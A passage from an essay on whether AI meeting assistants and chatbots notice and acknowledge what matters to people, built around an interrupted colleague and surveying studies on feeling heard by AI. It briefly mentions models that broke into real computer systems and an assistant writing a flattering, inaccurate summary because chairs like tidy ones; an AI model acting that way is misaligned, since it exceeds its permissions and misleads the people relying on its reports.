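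M looked again, and a system should also be able to revise its first view when the details change. Suppose its summary of the first half of the meeting describes Ruth's point about the supplier as "still open", and in the second half she says, "Mark has covered my point about the supplier now." The system should then remove the words "still open". It should keep them if the chair only complains that the summary makes the meeting look badly run, because that complaint is no evidence about Ruth.

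It is harder to test whether a system knows when to say nothing, because it may leave a fact out either from discretion or because it missed the fact. One approach is to have it write for different readers. A version for the client should leave out the interruptions, but it shouldn't state that Ruth explained the delay. If the system writes "cause under review" for the client and "Ruth did not finish" for the team, it has probably picked up the same fact both times and used it differently.

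Samir might notice everything and still go back to his laptop, so the system's actions matter too. Kilov and colleagues tested only whether models pick out the relevant features of their 1,000 stories, and they warn that doing well on written cases doesn't show competence in practice. A simple further test would be to have the assistant draft the agenda for the next meeting and see whether Ruth's explanation is on it.

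Finally, the system has to accept correction from the people concerned. Bäckström points out that when we ask someone what she is smiling about, we expect her to know the answer without observing herself. So if Ruth replies, "I had finished, and I wanted the write-up," her word should count for more than the same message from Mark. She may be saying it only because she is afraid of the chair, but the assistant has no good way of knowing that, and overruling her would take her turn away again. Researchers could test for this by sending the same correction under both names and comparing the results. Even a model that passed wouldn't help Ruth if only the chair saw the summary, because she would have no chance to correct it.

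### Whose sense of what matters?

These tests assume that Ruth's unfinished sentence matters. But in some teams people talk over each other to show interest, and in others it is rude for a junior person to try even twice to rejoin the discussion. A system without knowledge of Punjabi family life might identify Manjit, who brought her cousin no shawl, as just a rich woman who gave nothing.

Current tests are unlikely to expose this kind of mistake. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their stories are all in English and organised with a Western classification of moral concerns. They use the classification only to vary the stories, and they note that psychologists dispute the theory behind it. The way they produced the stories may matter more. Claude Opus 4.6 drew up the themes from a dictionary of over 3,000 words scored for moral content, GPT-5.4 wrote the stories, and both models then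 took the test. If some people attach moral weight to something that neither model associates with morality, such as who provides a dead woman's shroud, the test will probably have no story about it, so models won't lose marks for missing it.

It isn't obvious whose sense of salience developers should use instead. If they train a system on its users' ratings, it will learn what chairs like to read. If they average the views of many people, it will learn what most people notice, and may overlook the ill man at the pole whom most passengers take for a drunk. Ruth knows most about her own situation, but Mark is also involved, and a record she considers fair may look to him like an accusation.

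A reasonable compromise would be to give the assistant a modest default that most groups could accept, such as recording which points people didn't get to finish, and let each group correct it. A team could tell the assistant that its members always talk over each other and don't mind. But the people who give that instruction may be the ones who interrupt. Somebody would still have to ask the quieter members separately, whatever method was used to train the assistant.

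### Attention that keeps records

To see Ruth in particular, a system needs to know her history. An assistant couldn't tell from one transcript whether she usually gets the write-ups, but from twenty it could find that she had written eight of the last ten plans. Joan, similarly, could discover her bias only from a record of fifty journeys. But the assistant could also use those transcripts to work out who hesitates, who disagrees with the chair and who has been speaking less since the spring. The chair could then write in Ruth's appraisal that she goes quiet under pressure.

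Samir's attention is less of a threat to Ruth than the software is. He was in the room as a colleague, she could see him looking, and he will forget most of what he saw. If he repeats it, she can take it up with him. The software covers every meeting and keeps a record that anyone with access can search, and Ruth can't watch the people who search it the way neighbours can watch each other. An employer can also put the record to a new use without changing the software, because a new manager only has to search it for something different.

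Cameras and microphones could supply some of the faces and tones that the transcript leaves out, but they would make this problem worse, and the benefit is doubtful because a frown may have nothing to do with the discussion. It would be safer for the assistant to record unfinished business rather than moods, to show any pattern to the person it concerns before showing a manager, and to delete the transcript once the team has approved the summary. Nobody could then find out that Ruth had written eight plans out of ten, but the department wouldn't need to know that if it assigned the write-ups from an alphabetical list.

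### Do people feel heard by AI?

Ruth might also tell a chatbot what happened after the meeting. A good deal of evidence now suggests that this could make her feel better. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-generated messages made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they realised a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), these effects roughly cancelled out in Yin et al.'s experiment, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

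Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, especially when a reply emphasised sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. They rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that its author had used AI.

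More recent studies label the replies truthfully and let people choose between human and AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants in four studies chose a human reply 57 to 62% of the time, yet those who chose an AI reply felt more heard. The gap was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies, but only 0.21 when the human replies came from a collection that earlier researchers had selected for quality. So part of AI's advantage is over people who aren't very good at writing empathic replies. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort, which was a mistake if they meant effort in the human sense, and the more effort they perceived, the more heard they felt.

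People in those studies rated AI replies only when they had asked for them, and ratings depend on whether people wanted an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Most preferred the chatbot, perhaps because a live conversation with a stranger is more exposing than a single written reply. Those who wanted the chatbot and got it rated the conversation clearly higher than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human and got the chatbot found it no more empathic than a human listener. The chatbot's replies were equally empathic whether or not people had wanted a chatbot, at least according to another language model that scored them.

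*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) comes closest to Ruth's case because it covers support after rude remarks and social slights. Its six studies, with 3,341 participants, found that AI helped because people worried less that it would think badly of them and because it showed more empathy than they expected from a machine. Both reasons depend on people's initial belief that AI doesn't feel much, so the benefits may change as people get used to it.

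*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) found that readers felt more heard by language models' replies to online harassment than by those of laypeople or mental health professionals. The models suggested 5.6 ways of coping per reply, compared with 1.3 for the humans. But Yin and colleagues had credited AI's success partly to its restraint in giving practical advice, so it isn't clear what makes these replies work. The size of the advantage is also unclear. GPT-4o's scores for how well the replies took the victim's perspective put the models 3.2 points ahead of the professionals, while human readers' scores put them only 0.7 points ahead.

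The models' scores also varied far less than the humans'. This could reflect a reliable standard, which is useful to somebody in distress at three in the morning, or it could mean that everybody gets much the same reply. We can't tell which from the study, because it gave the helpers an insult, such as "You're an idiot," and almost nothing about the person who had received it.

### Why feeling heard isn't enough

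People can feel heard by someone who isn't listening, and skilled swindlers depend on this. Freire and colleagues use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent, responsive language, much as people see faces in clouds. They conclude that the strength of the impression isn't evidence for it, but not that every such impression is wrong. Conversely, Samir may understand exactly what happened to Ruth and speak to the chair about it, but she won't feel heard if he never tells her.

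Changing a detail of Ruth's account would better test whether a chatbot has taken in what she told it. If she says instead that she had wanted the write-up, the chatbot should no longer offer sympathy for the extra work. A reply that would suit many users might comfort all of them, but it wouldn't show that the system had picked out anything specific to Ruth.

A bigger limitation is that these studies ask only the person talking to the system. In the meeting example, that person is the chair, who would probably feel very well served by the poor summary. Ruth, like Tom's brother, doesn't get to rate the answer. If developers measure success by how well understood their users feel, they can improve the score without helping the people their users talk about.

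Feeling heard may also change whom people turn to. After the five-minute conversations, 70.1% of the people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. Among those assigned to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters every day, the share who said they would discuss personal issues with AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who said they would discuss them with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely changed among people assigned to impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, not records of what people did, and most people would still talk to a human. But if Ruth tells only a chatbot, her colleagues have no chance to hear her out.

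### Can a system acknowledge anyone?

For many purposes, it may not matter whether anything in the software cares about the person. If Ruth gets to explain about the supplier, she has most of what she needed from the summary. Wenger and colleagues report a similar argument from people who defend AI empathy, who say that what counts is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for, and that a system that never tires can offer that to people who have nobody else. Bergner and colleagues build this into their method by treating listening as a matter of wording, not experience, though they don't propose that AI replace therapists or friends. On this view, a system is morally competent if it identifies what matters and responds suitably.

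Freire and colleagues distinguish this from moral competence in a strong sense, which requires the ability to evaluate, have motives, take responsibility and be concerned for others. They think current language models lack it. One reason is that a person's moral decisions affect that person's own life, while a model's don't. Another is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, depending on the prompt, and may have no stable standpoint of its own.

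That second reason matters for acknowledgment because, on Witherspoon's account, acknowledging someone commits people to something. If the assistant tells Ruth, "You didn't get to finish," and the next week writes in a summary that she did, she can call it unreliable, but it would be odd to call it inconsiderate. Developers would do well to give it a memory and make it more consistent, but if it still let her down, she would have to complain to the chair or the company that made it.

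Cavell's formula is that one must "do or reveal something". The assistant can do something, such as putting Ruth's point on the agenda, but it is much less clear that it has anything to reveal. Only Ruth seems to have the vulnerability that Bäckström associates with shared knowledge. According to Raveendhran and Foulk, people find AI comforting partly because they don't expect it to judge them. But if Ruth wants a colleague to know what happened and think no less of her, an assistant that couldn't have thought less of her can't give her that.

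Some of this would change if AI systems had experiences. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers typically put the chance that such systems existed in 2024 at 1%, by 2034 at 25%, and by 2100 at 70%. These are guesses, made without an agreed theory, but they make it unwise to say that no machine could ever acknowledge anyone.

For now, the more practical question is whether a system helps people acknowledge one another. The better summary gives the chair a reason to go to Ruth and say, "You were telling us about the supplier," whereas the poor summary removes that reason. The chair could also ask the assistant to send Ruth a warm apology. It might be beautifully written, but an apology is supposed to show that the chair has thought about what happened, and if Ruth guesses that the assistant wrote it, she may well conclude that the chair hasn't. The people in Rubin and colleagues'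 studies who suspected that AI had helped with a human reply seem to have drawn a similar conclusion.

### What the three claims would demand of a machine

The weak claim, that one must notice before one can act well, requires fairly little in Ruth's case. A simple program could use the transcript's timestamps to flag anyone who breaks off twice and doesn't speak again. It would need no moral sensitivity and would often help. But it would miss a colleague who talked freely all morning and avoided the one subject she was afraid to raise. No programmer can write a rule in advance for every case like that, so to help in such cases, a system has to pick out what matters for itself.

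If the middle claim held for machines, good and bad assistants would differ mostly in what they notice. Researchers could test this by giving several assistants a note that states exactly what happened to Ruth and asking each for the summary. If the summaries became equally good, the assistants had previously differed in what they noticed. If one assistant still wrote that Ruth had explained the delay, because chairs like tidy summaries, its developers would need to change what they reward rather than what it detects. The models that broke into real computer systems after discounting the evidence in front of them suggest that this second result would sometimes occur.

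The strong claim, that how one attends is good or bad even if no act changes, is the hardest to apply. Suppose two assistants would give the same response to every possible transcript, but researchers find that in one of them the vectors for people like Ruth resemble those for contemptible things. With the two Samirs, many people object to the enjoyment itself, which is a feeling. If the assistant feels nothing, "contempt" is only a name for a pattern of numbers, and it is hard to say what would be bad about it. Engineers would be right to worry that the pattern might affect a later model's answers, but that is a worry about behaviour, and the strong claim is about attention that changes no behaviour. So the strong claim seems to demand nothing of a system without feelings or attitudes, though a system that had them could fail Ruth even if it wrote a perfect summary.
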